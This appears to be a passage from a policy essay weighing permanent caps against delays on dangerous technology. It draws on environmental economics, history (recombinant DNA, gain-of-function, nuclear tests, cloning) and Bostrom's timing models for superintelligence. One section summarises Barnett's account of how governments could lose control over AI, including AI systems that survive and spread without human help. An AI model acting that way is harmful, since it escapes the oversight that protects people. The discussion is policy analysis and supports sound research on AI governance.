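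In the third row, the harm is $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, and waiting becomes more attractive even though the bad case is worse. The good case improves by the same amount, so the average harm doesn't change. When the average is fixed, the value of waiting depends only on how much the country would regret the policy in the good case, which Pindyck calls a "good news principle". This result seems to count against precaution, but the discovery of a new danger usually worsens only the bad case and so raises the average. If the high figure rises to $50 and the low one stays at $10, the average becomes $30. The model sets today's harm equal to the average, so that is also $30, and acting now is better than waiting by about $0.33 billion.

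In an earlier model, from Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), the country can act at any time and the harm per ton keeps changing unpredictably. Without uncertainty, it should act once the harm reaches $16 a ton. If the harm typically moves by about 20 per cent a year, it should wait until $32, and at 40 per cent until about $60. The effect is weaker when the pollution lasts longer. Pindyck explains that adopting a policy commits the country to a different path for the whole future, while waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution. He concedes that the model may be extreme in assuming that none of the policy's cost can be recovered.

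His explanation works for harm that builds up gradually. One more year of carbon emissions adds slightly to the total, but one more year of work on a self-replicating weapon may add nothing or may produce the weapon, so waiting is no longer a small commitment.

Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, considers a related case, in which damage turns catastrophic at some unknown tipping point. He thinks this favours earlier and stronger action but doubts that it helps anyone decide how much to do. He asks whether countries should cut their emissions back to the level of 1930, and insists that he isn't being facetious.

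### Does irreversible damage matter in practice?

Kolstad analysed the same tension in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996). He then modelled the climate and the economy to see which of the two irreversibilities mattered more, and reported in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) that the build-up of greenhouse gases had no significant effect. Dijkstra and van Soest, in *Environmental Uncertainty and Irreversible Investments in Abatement Technology* (2003), take this to suggest that we need to worry only about irreversible investment.

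If the result held for technology in general, it would count strongly against caps. But Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, trace it to the way Kolstad represented irreversible damage. In his model, emissions cannot fall below zero, meaning that people can stop polluting but cannot take the gas back out of the air. This rule matters only if bad news would make them want to remove gas. In Kolstad's simulation it never did, because emitting less was always enough.

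Whether his finding carries over to another technology therefore depends on whether stopping would be enough after bad news. It would be enough if a new industry were slowly poisoning rivers that recover once the factories close. If an engineered virus were already spreading, people would want to undo what they had done, and the rule would matter a great deal. In the model of *Option values and the timing of climate policy*, irreversible climate change adds value to early action whenever there is any chance of reaching the point where the limit matters.

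Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, simulated people dividing a fixed income between consumption and equipment that reduces emissions. A catastrophe may strike in any period, and people learn how bad the damage is only when it does. When the chance of catastrophe did not depend on emissions, people generally invested a little less if they could not resell the equipment, and more if the gases were long-lasting. The effect of long-lasting gases was larger. When more gas in the air made a catastrophe more likely, being unable to resell the equipment no longer reduced investment, and long-lasting gases increased it more strongly, because early investment now also reduced the chance of catastrophe.

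Five years later, the same two economists used a two-period model in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* (Fisher and Narain, 2003) and again found that unrecoverable equipment costs discourage early investment, while lasting gases and avoidable risk encourage it. But this time the equipment costs had the strongest effect. The direction of each effect seems fairly secure, but which is strongest depends on the model.

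Pommeret and Prieur add a reason why the effect might go either way. If a pollution policy would be cheap, people can pollute more today because they have a good remedy in reserve. If it would be expensive, the remedy is worth less, so they should pollute less now. Unlike most earlier researchers, Pommeret and Prieur concluded from their calibrated model that ignoring irreversibility could lead to too much pollution. By the same reasoning, it is safer to go ahead with a technology when stopping later would be cheap.

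These models also give the distant future much less weight than people who worry about existential catastrophe do. Pindyck notes that at an interest rate of 4 per cent, $100 a century from now is worth about $2 today. At that rate, a harm that recurs every year for ever counts only 25 times as much as one year of it. Bostrom gives future lives the same weight as present ones, so on his view permanent damage would be vastly worse than it is in the climate models. The loss from a permanent cap would grow for the same reason, so dropping the discount rate doesn't settle which mistake is worse.

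### When bad news does not stop expansion

The example from the economics of waiting, in which expansion has a 0.4 chance of gaining 100 and a 0.6 chance of losing 80, can include the danger that people learn the truth and go ahead anyway. Let q be the chance that expansion goes ahead even though the evidence has turned against it. Perhaps too many companies have invested in it, or no country will stop before its rivals do, or the technology has already spread too far. Leaving the choice open is then worth

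0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × q × 80 = 40 − 48q.

The open choice is worth 28 if q is 0.25 and 16 if q is 0.5. Its value falls to zero at a q of about 0.83, and beyond that a permanent cap is better. In this example, an open choice can still be better than a permanent cap even with a lot of bad decision-making, but it has lost nearly half its value when q is 0.4.

The result is less favourable if people also misread the evidence. With evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time, the open choice was worth 22.4. If people always ignored unfavourable evidence, they would gain 8 from good futures they would otherwise have wrongly rejected (0.4 × 0.2 × 100), but lose 38.4 from bad futures they would otherwise have rightly rejected (0.6 × 0.8 × 80). If they ignore it with probability q, the open choice is worth 22.4 − 30.4q, which reaches zero when q is about 0.74.

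With q in the formula, the size of the possible loss, B, matters too. B dropped out before because people were sure to stop, so nobody ever suffered the loss.

| Loss if expansion goes badly (B) | Value of the open choice | A permanent cap is better when q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 − 48q | 0.83 |
| 800 | 40 − 480q | 0.083 |
| 8,000 | 40 − 4,800q | 0.0083 |

Unlimited damage changes the argument because, for any fixed gain, a large enough loss makes even a tiny chance of failing to stop intolerable. But the gain may also be very large. If the gain G and the loss B both rise tenfold, the dividing line returns to 0.83. Someone who gives astronomical weight to the bad futures therefore has to explain why the good ones should get less.

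The comparison also favors the cap by assuming that nobody ever breaks it. Suppose the people who would ignore bad news also break the cap, with the same chance q, and then expand regardless of the evidence, an outcome worth −8. The cap is then worth −8q, and the open choice is better at every value of q below 1. A defender of caps therefore needs a reason to think that people could hold back more easily today than later.

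### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) offers such a reason for artificial intelligence. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more capable AI. He examines how governments could lose the ability to impose a halt, or any other serious limit, before they decide whether they want one. He says that governments still have the option to restrain AI if they could impose restrictions strong enough to deal with the risks of further development once they came to believe those risks were unacceptable. In the example's terms, he is studying what makes q rise.

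Barnett assumes that governments would act mainly by limiting how much computing power anyone may use to train a new model. They have more control at that stage than at any later one. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a few are enough to run it. He identifies fifteen ways governments could lose this control, and grades each by how hard it would be to reverse.

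| Difficulty of reversing | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new approaches to AI that need far less computing power for training; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI systems that can survive and spread without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training across many scattered sites; the failure of limits on research; public dependence on AI; a world with more rival powers, or at war |
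| Reversible | Unreliable monitoring of chips; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept inspection; a lack of penalties for violations |

Everything in the top row is knowledge or software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Three of the four reversible developments are political. A government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year, and Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection of their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

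The spread of hardware falls in between. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, so for now governments could find most of it. But the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. The danger depends on how many chips are unaccounted for, not on their share of the total, because a small share of a very large stock might be enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett thinks it would be much easier to track new chips than to find those that companies have already sold.

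More efficient training methods weaken any limit on computing power, even if no more chips are made. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need only one chip in about ten and a half years at the lower rate, or in less than three years at the higher rate. Nobody knows whether progress will continue at either pace, but a limit that depends on large data centres would fail long before one chip was enough.

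A dangerous model is even harder to reverse once it exists. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" covers models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could greatly help to develop such a model, and models that somebody could modify to do either. Governments could not rely on deleting one, because the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, training normally leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival government that none remains. They would then have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it, and even that might be hopeless if the developer had published the model. This case therefore fails the test that Kolstad's climate model passed, because after bad news about such a model, it would not be enough to stop training new ones.

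These developments also make one another worse. For example, missing chips matter more as training methods improve. Barnett expects no clear warning, since nobody knows how many missing chips are too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early.

Pindyck's question about 1930 applies here, because an invisible point of no return could justify almost any restriction at almost any time. Barnett's recommendations are more modest than his argument might allow. He wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing in a few places, develop reliable ways to check what chips are doing, require companies to report what their models can do, and begin talks between the United States and China. He says explicitly that these steps are not a halt, and he expects their cost to be relatively small. In the example, lowering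 q from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the value of the open choice from 16 to 20.8, so steps that achieved this would be worthwhile at any cost below 4.8.

But the grades are one researcher's judgment, and he works for an institute with a position on the question. He also lists only the ways people could lose the ability to stop, and not the ways they could lose the ability to start again, which might include experts retiring or an inspectorate refusing to close. Barnett acknowledges that governments would need much the same apparatus to slow AI as to halt it. If they build it as a precaution, later rulers will inherit it, which is the danger Bostrom called turnkey totalitarianism.

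It is also not certain that there is still time to stop. Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing models because he does not regard them as catastrophically dangerous. But his definition of dangerous models includes those that could greatly speed up the development of other dangerous ones, and he notes that AI companies are racing to automate their own research. Models may be close to meeting that definition, and people could easily disagree about whether a given model does.

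### Early claims on space

Space settlement is the kind of expansion that opponents of caps most want to keep possible, but limiting it might also preserve options. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes delaying large-scale settlement and restricting early claims on resources beyond Earth.

He gives two reasons. First, the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could use that energy to outgrow everyone else without fighting them. Second, almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and the way people first divide them could last for an extremely long time.

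A short lead in space could become a permanent advantage. Suppose two countries each double their holdings in space every six months, and one started two years before the other. The leader is four doublings ahead, so it always owns sixteen times as much as its rival. The rival can hope to catch up while there is more to claim. But at this pace a billionfold expansion takes only about fifteen years, and when nothing is left to claim, the leader has sixteen-seventeenths of the total. No later improvement in the rival's technology will create more to share.

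MacAskill describes several forms a restriction could take. Countries could ban the ownership or use of certain space resources, require international approval for claims, or rely on informal norms. The rules could be temporary, or take effect only when some condition was met, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. A new treaty could allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only for science. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, because few of the people involved expect rapid expansion into space within the next few decades. The United States currently takes a permissive view of private mining in space, and the Outer Space Treaty is unclear about which private uses of space it forbids.

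Delaying space settlement would limit expansion rather than capability, since engineers could keep building better rockets in the meantime. The delay would also be mostly reversible, because nearly all the planets and stars would still be there if a later generation decided that settlement would be good. But if the present generation hands them out and later regrets it, the owners will probably not give them back. On Bostrom's long view of delay, little would be lost by waiting, though people who hope to live in space themselves would lose more.

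The proposal could still go wrong in the way that caps do. If every country had to approve a claim, any one of them could block settlement for ever, which would remove the choice the restriction was meant to protect. A country that ignored the rules while others obeyed them would face less competition and might end up with an even larger share. Some authority would again need lasting power, in this case to watch for secret launches.

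### Which options, and whose?

The advice to keep options open supports neither caps nor expansion until someone says which options matter. A worldwide ban on launches would preserve humanity's ability to decide together how to use space, but it would remove each country's ability to go now. Free settlement would do the reverse. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that groups that leave in different directions may never again be able to act together.

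Two proposals for keeping options open can conflict. Forethought suggests that democratic allies of the United States could build more data centres and advanced chip factories, so that no single country holds all the power once AI far exceeds human abilities. Barnett wants chip manufacturing to stay in few places, and would send the equipment only to countries likely to accept inspection. More factories would protect smaller countries' ability to bargain but make it harder for the world to stop. The two aims are compatible if every country with a factory agrees to inspections, but each additional country is another that might refuse.

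It also matters who has the options. A cap may protect the choices of people a thousand years from now but deny a cure to someone who is ill today. A technology that gives its owners many new choices may leave everyone else with fewer, as a dominant power's weapons would. Counting the remaining options hides these differences, since many may be trivial or belong to people who would misuse them.

Once people agree on which options matter, they can compare a mistaken cap with a mistaken permission. The damage from a mistaken cap depends on the good it prevents and the chance that nobody ever lifts it, while the damage from a mistaken permission depends on the harm that follows and the chance that nobody can stop it. For claims on distant stars, a mistaken restriction looks much easier to undo than a mistaken permission. The same may be true of a ban on one narrow and very dangerous weapon.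 It is much less clear for a general ban on technology, because such a ban would prevent far more good, and the authority needed to enforce it might never give up its power.

A temporary limit may avoid the worst of both mistakes. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* supports this in one respect, since Kolstad's climate model suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it can leave people more flexibility. But a temporary cap has that advantage only if it actually ends.

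## Do temporary limits on technology get lifted?

In 2023, a critic of a long pause in AI development sorted past moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans. The first group included the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA and the 2014 pause in American funding for gain-of-function research. The second included the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, followed by a treaty in 1963, and national moratoriums on human cloning and on heritable changes to the human genome. The critic feared that a pause in AI would also become indefinite.

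Two of these cases now look different. Gain-of-function research is under tighter limits than before, and the nuclear test moratorium collapsed two years before the treaty.

### Recombinant DNA

By 1973, biologists could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, so an altered strain might spread unpredictably. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

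The eleven signatories, some of whom were building such molecules themselves, wanted the pause to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Nobody could enforce the pause, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it.

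About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work on recombinant DNA should resume. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) matched the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk. It continued to defer a few experiments, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. NIH issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. At the strictest level, laboratories needed airlocks and staff had to shower before leaving. Some experiments required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

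The main pause lasted seven months and ended before anyone had shown that the research was safe. The Asilomar statement said that the hazards had been extremely difficult to evaluate. But the participants had realised that they could build weakened bacteria, which might make the experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude". Evidence that the dangers were minimal emerged over the next few years, as laboratories worked under the guidelines and NIH amended them. This was partly what Fisher and Hanemann called dependent learning, since researchers had to do the experiments, cautiously, to learn how dangerous they were.

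The guidelines have lasted far longer than the moratorium. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed them in 2026, and that August the agency published a draft policy to replace them.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a germ or toxin so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. Scientists do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines. In January 2012, after two teams made a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause of 60 days, but it lasted a year.

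In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the American government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause did not bind private funders or other countries, and the government could end it at any time. An expert board advised on what should come next, and NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a procedure for reviewing such projects individually.

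In May 2025, an executive order told agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research at least until a new policy was complete. The order allowed 120 days to write the policy, but the work took more than a year. The White House approved the policy on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The suspension had led to a ban, which NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) described as the first explicit prohibition on such research.

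The prohibition covers only federally supported research, though officials will consider extending it to private funding, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The policy also allows for developing essential medical products. It was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, and in early September NIH was still pausing any project that might fall under it.

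The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. The government held that the potential benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks. If the government is right, lifting the earlier pause in 2017 may have been a mistake.

### Nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on ending nuclear tests on 31 October 1958. The American and British governments suspended testing for a year while they negotiated, and the Soviet Union stopped a few days later. The moratorium covered every kind of test, but it rested on separate announcements, so each government could end it alone. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, though it did not. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history before the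 end of October. The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union did.

The 1963 treaty was therefore a new limit, narrower but firmer, which the same three governments negotiated after the moratorium failed. It forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows them underground because the governments could not agree on inspections to distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes. The treaty has no end date, but any party may leave on three months' notice. France and China never joined, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

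The treaty remains in force, but it did not cap nuclear capability. Testing moved underground, engineers kept improving their designs, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled before peaking in 1986. A limit on one way of developing a technology can last for decades while the technology advances.

### Cloning and heritable genome editing

Scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within days, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off voluntarily. His bioethics commission concluded that trying to clone a child was not yet safe, and recommended a ban that Congress would have to review after three to five years. Congress never passed one, but Britain and many other countries banned the practice with no end date.

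Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants would inherit. A Council of Europe treaty, also from 1997, forbids it in ratifying countries. In the United States, a clause in the annual budget has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of it since the end of 2015. The clause expires with each budget, but Congress has renewed it each year.

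In 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and China tightened its laws. In 2019, a group of scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed a worldwide moratorium of perhaps five years. In 2025, three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

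Britain has made one exception. Some children inherit serious diseases through their mothers' mitochondria, small structures in the cell that carry their own DNA. Since 2015, British law has allowed clinics to use healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg if the national fertility regulator approves each case, and by July 2025 doctors had reported eight births. The American budget clause blocks the same treatment. Both countries had access to the same science, but in Britain a permanent regulator could allow one use without lifting the wider ban.

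### Why did some limits end and others harden?

| Limit | Who had to report or decide | What they had to settle | Who wanted the limit lifted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | An international conference, then an NIH committee | How to contain altered organisms | Most researchers in the field | Mostly lifted in seven months |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | A federal advisory board and the health department | How to review risky projects | Many virologists | Lifted after three years |
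| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | The White House science office | Which research to forbid | Many microbiologists | Became a prohibition |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Three governments | How to detect secret tests | Weapons laboratories | Collapsed after three years |
| Human cloning, from 1997 | National legislatures | Safety, and whether cloning people is acceptable at all | Very few people | Many indefinite bans |
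| Heritable editing, from 1997 | National legislatures and regulators | Safety, and whether to alter future generations | Some families, scientists and companies | Mostly still banned |

A named review body seems to help, but its instructions matter more than whether it exists. Two bodies with different instructions can both finish on time and reach opposite results. The scientists at Asilomar and the officials who ended the 2014 pause had to work out how research could continue, whereas the officials who wrote the 2026 policy had to decide what to stop.

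Limits also ended sooner when they depended on a technical question that people could answer while the limit was in force. Biologists could design weakened bacteria without doing the experiments they had put off. By contrast, even if cloning were proven safe, much of the opposition to it would remain, because many people think it is wrong to create a child that way.

The main pressure to lift the limits on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research came from scientists who wanted to continue their work. Commercial demand mattered less. Recombinant DNA had no practical application yet when most of the moratorium ended in 1975, though industry soon took an interest. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Few companies wanted gain-of-function research in 2017.

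These explanations are hard to separate because they tend to apply to the same cases. In 1974, the researchers imposed the pause on themselves, wanted it to end, faced a problem they could partly solve and had a meeting planned to discuss it. There are too few cases to tell whether any one of these would have been enough or whether all of them were necessary.

The choice of cases could also mislead. In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas warns that people remember dangerous weapons and failed arms control much better than technologies nobody built. He counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Many had no formal moratorium to lift, so they would not appear in a list like the one above. These programmes suggest that restraint is more common than the famous cases imply, but they provide little evidence about whether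 governments lift restrictions when they should.

Most of these limits stopped one practice in certain countries or withdrew one source of money, and left related research free to continue. None resembles a worldwide cap on technology in general. Their narrow scope made them easier to accept, which may have helped some to last, but it also let people keep learning in other ways, which gave them reasons to change the rules.

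### How a pause could go on for ever

A pause can become permanent even if nobody wants it to. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists ways a pause in AI could backfire. One is that it "calcifies into a de facto permaban", and the paper describes two ways this could happen.

The first is procrastination. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of cold water. A constant discount rate could explain the hesitation only if it were about 50 per cent a minute, which would make anything an hour away almost worthless to the swimmer. People don't discount the rest of their lives that steeply, but they are especially impatient about immediate costs and benefits.

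Suppose that lifting a cap would cause 10 units of harm at once, through disruption and risk, and bring 15 units of benefit a year later. Officials give full weight to whatever happens today and half weight to everything later. To them, lifting the cap today is worth −10 + ½ × 15 = −2.5, while planning to lift it next year is worth ½ × (−10 + 15) = 2.5. So they decide to wait, sincerely intending to lift it in a year. When the year is over, the harm is again immediate and the benefit is again a year away, so they make the same calculation and postpone again.

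The second way can happen even if each person's preferences stay consistent. Very old or sick people may die before a technology arrives that could save them, so they have the most to lose from waiting. Healthy middle-aged people can often wait for it to become safer. Suppose the officials in charge are always about fifty and healthy, and always prefer to wait another twenty years. In 2040 they would plan to lift the cap in 2060, but by then a new group of fifty-year-olds would be in charge and would prefer 2080. Each later group would delay it again, so the cap would never end even though no individual changed their mind.

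The terms of a pause can make it harder to lift. If AI developers have to prove that a system is safe and nobody knows how, the pause continues by default. The 1974 letter avoided this problem by accepting good containment in place of proof. Bostrom also points out that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that lifting it would cause a sudden and dangerous jump in capability. That jump could grow every year, giving officials a better reason to refuse each time they considered lifting the pause.

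Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless procrastination. If a leading AI company paused alone, it would have a reason to resume once a rival caught up. A national moratorium could last longer, especially if a political movement had stigmatized the technology. A strictly enforced international ban would be the most likely to become permanent, because no other country could continue the work. He worries most about a single dominant power, or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

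Rivalry can also end a pause that ought to continue. It helped end the test moratorium in 1961, even though the governments involved had not learned that testing was harmless. In the earlier notation, rivalry raises r, the chance that people lift a cap when lifting it would be good, but it also raises q, the chance that they go ahead even though the evidence has turned against doing so. A world authority could lower q, but only by removing rivalry, which is one of the main forces that would correct the authority's own mistakes.

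### Why a plateau might not last

Bostrom sees a reason to expect limits on technology to end over very long periods, since a plateau is more likely to break the longer it has to last. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he asks what would have to be true for people to give up technological progress for good.

For a halt to technology to keep human life on a plateau, enough people would have to turn against progress to overcome what now looks like an unstoppable process. They would then have to stop research everywhere, so that no country or underground movement continued it. Later generations would have to keep the policy for tens of thousands of years and beyond. Enforcement would also have to work without transforming human life. A government might hold technology down with worldwide surveillance or drugs that change what people want, but those tools could change society so much that the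 plateau would already have ended.

The last condition mostly reflects how Bostrom defines his question, so it offers little hope. He asks whether the *human condition* could stay as it is, and a world of mind control would count as a radical change. Rulers in such a world could still impose a permanent cap on everything they forbade.

He also notes that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half-century, the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100. That trend makes it unlikely that progress will stop by itself at today's level, but it is weaker evidence about an enforced cap, which would be meant to break the trend.

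The argument from time depends on whether the chance of ending a cap stays reasonably steady. If a cap has a 10 per cent chance of ending in every decade, the chance that it lasts a thousand years is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But suppose the chance is 10 per cent in the first decade and halves in every decade after that, as the enforcers improve their methods and people forget the alternatives. The chance that the cap never ends is then

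0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …,

which settles at about 81 per cent. In both cases, the cap has the same chance of surviving its first ten years. Someone watching for one decade could not tell which kind it was.

All four histories are short compared with the billion years for which the Earth may remain habitable. The nuclear treaty has lasted 63 years, and the bans on human cloning that followed Dolly less than half as long. Bans that long can deny a treatment to a whole generation of patients. A cap that has lasted fifty years is a long delay, but it leads to permanent stagnation only if people never lift it. When opponents of a pause call a ban "indefinite", they usually mean that it has no end date, so it could turn out to be temporary or permanent.

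Since a plateau can also end in collapse, even certainty that every cap must end would not make r equal to 1.

### What this means for r

To estimate r, the chance that people lift a cap *if lifting it would be good*, one would have to judge whether each past moratorium should have ended, not just count how many did. Most biologists would say people were right to relax the limits on recombinant DNA. Someone who thinks cloning children is wrong will not count the surviving bans as failures, and people still disagree about whether the government should have resumed funding gain-of-function research in 2017.

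With that caution, the histories give some reason to expect a higher r when a cap is narrow, when the people who want the technology help write the terms, and when the terms name a condition those people can meet without breaking the cap. A standing body with the power to allow exceptions may also help, as it did in Britain. There is reason to expect a lower r when the objection is moral, when officials must prove a technology safe before permitting it, or when renewing the limit is politically easier than ending it.

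r could be much lower for a worldwide cap on technology in general than any of these cases suggests. In every case, other countries, other funders or rival governments remained outside the limit or could leave it. A worldwide cap would work only if nobody could stay outside it or leave.

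## How long a delay is worth accepting?

Someone who rejects a permanent cap can still favour a long delay. Bostrom took this position in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), although the paper begins by estimating how many lives a delay would lose. He supposed that ten billion people could live around an average star. Our supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars, so it could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each of them lived for a hundred years, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose about 30 trillion lives.

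Even so, Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a delay uses up only a little of that time, whereas extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so by his reckoning, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The comparison shows how much delay a given gain in safety would justify, but not how long that gain would take to achieve or what might happen to people in the meantime.

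### Binder's rule

A model that Damon Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom summarises in a later paper, weighs the risk of waiting against the risk of launching a technology. It concerns superintelligence but applies to any technology that is dangerous to introduce and would protect people afterwards. Each year before the launch, there is a probability h that some other disaster destroys civilisation. The launch itself destroys civilisation with probability P, and otherwise ends all the danger. Safety research reduces P by a proportion s each year.

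After a wait of t years, the chance of a good outcome is e^(−ht) × (1 − P). One more year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch, 1 − P, by a proportion sP/(1 − P). It also lowers the chance of surviving until the launch by a proportion h. People should therefore wait until

sP/(1 − P) = h.

Suppose a launch today would carry a 20 per cent risk of failure, that this risk falls by 5 per cent of its current value each year, and that other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year. At first, waiting another year raises the chance of a successful launch by 0.05 × 0.2/0.8 = 1.25 per cent and lowers the chance of surviving to launch by only 0.1 per cent. The two effects become equal after about 46 years, when the launch risk has fallen to about 2 per cent. Launching then gives about a 94 per cent chance of a good outcome, compared with 80 per cent for launching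 immediately.

The answer changes if h is one person's annual chance of dying. For someone with 40 years left to live on average, that chance is about 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent. Waiting a year still improves the odds of success by only 1.25 per cent, so a person who cares only about living to see the technology should want it at once.

| Danger while waiting | Yearly chance | Launch when the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 20 per cent |
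|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction only | 0.0005 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 152 years |
| Moderate danger to civilisation | 0.1 per cent | 2 per cent | 46 years |
| High danger to civilisation | 1 per cent | 17 per cent | 4 years |
| One person's death | 2.5 per cent | 33 per cent | None |

The first row uses Cremer and Kemp's upper figure for natural extinction, 0.05 per cent a century. Even at that low rate, the acceptable wait is far less than ten million years, because after 150 years of steady progress there is hardly any risk left for further delay to remove. Each tenfold cut in the yearly risk of waiting adds only about 46 years to the acceptable delay.

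The wait also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the launch risk. If the risk fell by 1 per cent a year instead of 5, the 46 years would become 79. But if it fell by only 0.1 per cent a year, people should launch at once, since waiting would expose them to more danger than it removed.

### Counting only people now alive

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing.

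His simplest model has two options, to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

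(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The threshold compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that people should accept a 97 per cent risk if they could reduce it by waiting. Bostrom's next model allows for delay. He finds that the best wait is

t = (1/s) × ln[P₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)],

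where P₀ is the risk of launching today, m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death now, and m₁ is the risk after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, they should launch at once. Binder's rule leads to the same formula with h in place of m₀ and zero in place of m₁. The two models therefore disagree mainly about whose survival counts, one person's or civilisation's.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
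|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once | Never |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14 years | 31 years | 36 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

(For a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the published table has 14.3 years. A reader of Bostrom's paper noticed that the formula gives 31.4.)

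The longest delays are worth accepting when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. A short delay is enough if the risk falls quickly, and if it hardly falls at all, people would grow old and die waiting for a very small reduction in risk.

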